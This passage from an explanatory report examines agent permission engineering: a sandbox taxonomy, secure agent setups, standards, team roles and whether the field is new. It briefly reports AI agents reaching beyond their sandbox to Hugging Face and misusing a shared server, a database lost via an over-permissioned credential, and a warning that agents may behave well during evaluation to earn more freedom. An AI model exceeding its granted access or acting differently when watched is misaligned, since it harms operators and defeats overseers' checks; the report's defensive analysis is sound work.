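The taxonomy is an open project on GitHub, at version 1.0 and "pending community review". georgebuilds reports that 26 products have been scored but names only 18. The project includes a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, but Coder's chief executive notes in TechRadar that nearly all the published scores come from reading documentation.

The signs of use are modest. Openflows' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (2026), an entry drafted by a language model, lists 71 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks. In November 2026, akingscote organized a survey of sandboxing around the seven layers but renamed "credential management" to "data protection" and broadened the name of the observability layer. The layers seem useful enough for others to borrow, but their names are not yet standard.

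Coder's chief executive also used public disclosures to try to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. He gave the network a 2, and credentials and action governance a 0 or 1 each. OpenAI had not published enough for him to score compute isolation, resource limits or files. The exercise was still useful because it produced a specific list of facts to request from OpenAI. He also identified two gaps in the taxonomy, which does not score what happens after containment fails, such as automatic withdrawal of credentials, or how quickly a warning reaches a person.

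### Methods and standards

Agent permission work passes the test of reusable methods fairly well, because teams can already copy one another's work. GitLab reuses Anthropic's sandbox runtime, and an Apache project has published its own configuration in Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*. Its developers designed the setup to prevent three failures: an agent that reads a password file to save the user a step, a malicious instruction in an incoming report, and a session that inherits keys through environment variables. They also explain the reason for each layer, so that another team can add a permitted host without weakening the rest.

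Standards are less advanced. The six agencies call the relevant standards immature, and NIST is still preparing its practice guide on agent identity. The Cloud Security Alliance has an AI Controls Matrix with 243 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). A related certification scheme starts with self-assessment. Both apply to AI systems generally, so a certificate alone doesn't show that an agent's access matches its task.

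### Training, jobs and teams

MassiveScale.AI offers training and certification in the Agentic Trust Framework, whose specification it maintains. Identity specialists, by contrast, can study standards that many companies use.

Research on agent permissions draws on several existing areas. Surapani and colleagues had to combine work on access control, identity management, privacy and agent security, and found that earlier studies had addressed parts of the problem separately. That suggests the subject doesn't clearly belong to any one field, though new specialties often begin this way.

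Published designs mostly divide the work among people who already have other jobs. The six agencies address their advice to developers, vendors and operators. The Agentic Trust Framework requires approval from a technical owner and a business owner, adds the security team for Senior agents, and adds a risk committee for Principal ones. Red Hat describes an agent system as five nested layers, from infrastructure to model, each with a different owner.

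Dividing the work this way can leave nobody responsible for the combined result. At OpenAI, the staff who repaired the package server in July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The closest thing to a dedicated role is the "agent owner" in the Cloud Security Alliance's June paper, who directs and governs agents. The last two tests remain undecided, because a role in a framework and a course from one company don't show that employers hire for the role or that universities teach the subject.

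### What organizations do

The available independent counts mostly measure interest in agents and the supply of tools. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) charted new Google searches for agent products, yearly papers on Google Scholar and product releases. These counts showed a sharp rise in interest in 2025, but they do not measure how many agents run in a sandbox or hold narrow credentials.

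Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that agents can use through MCP, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Researchers found them by searching public repositories, and a growing share of them take actions. The sample leaves out private company tools and may include many that nobody uses, so it measures what agents could connect to rather than what companies have allowed. Surapani and colleagues also cite work showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the host machine.

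Reavis estimates that most organizations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy and no technical enforcement of its limits. This is an informed opinion, based on conversations and unnamed surveys, with no sample size given. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a single case, an anonymous healthcare IT team that adopted its ladder after a near-miss. The timeline in that account is inconsistent, because two weeks as an Intern and four as a Junior cannot fit within "the first month".

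Product records, such as Anthropic's count of Claude Code sessions that skip permission checks, are more direct evidence because they record what users did. But they come from vendors, and each covers one product. None of these sources shows how many organizations enforce least privilege on their agents.

### Is the work new?

The six agencies argue that organizations should not treat AI security as a "separate or standalone discipline". Agents run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. When the failing-test agent tries to open a private key, the kernel can block it as it would any other program. The agencies want organizations to have strong authentication, least privilege and credentials that expire before they introduce agents, though a company needs these controls even if it never deploys one.

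Many of the incidents support this view. PocketOS lost its database through a credential with too many permissions, and OpenAI's agents misused a server that many jobs shared. The principles that would have prevented such failures are also old.

On the other side, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025) claims that established identity systems "can't keep up" because they were designed for human users and fixed applications. An agent chooses its own steps, may start other agents and may need different access halfway through a job. The alliance proposes new kinds of digital identifiers and credentials. These could help establish which agent is requesting access, but they would not show whether its task requires that access.

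Of the three sets of rights in the push example, ordinary identity management can supply A, the agent's rights, and D, the developer's. It has no reliable way to work out T, the rights this task needs, from a sentence such as "fix the failing test". Companies have never worked out T precisely for employees either, and have relied on supervision and professional duty instead. So the problem of open-ended tasks is old, but those substitutes don't work well for agents.

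The difficulty of testing agents is a stronger reason to develop new methods. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. That undermines the promotion ladder, because an agent could behave well until it has earned more freedom. The problem matters less for a sandbox, which an engineer can test by trying to cross the boundary.

The agencies also think that analysing components one at a time is not enough, because failures can arise from how agents, tools and people interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding such failures that already has a security version. They also ask organizations to strengthen AI-specific security practices alongside established controls. Security teams can add methods like these to their existing frameworks without founding a separate discipline.

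On this evidence, agent permission engineering is best described as a specialty forming within computer security. A company's security team can already give each agent a separate identity, shorten the life of its credentials and restrict where it can send data. The team also needs people who study how models behave to estimate what access a task requires and test whether an agent stays within it.
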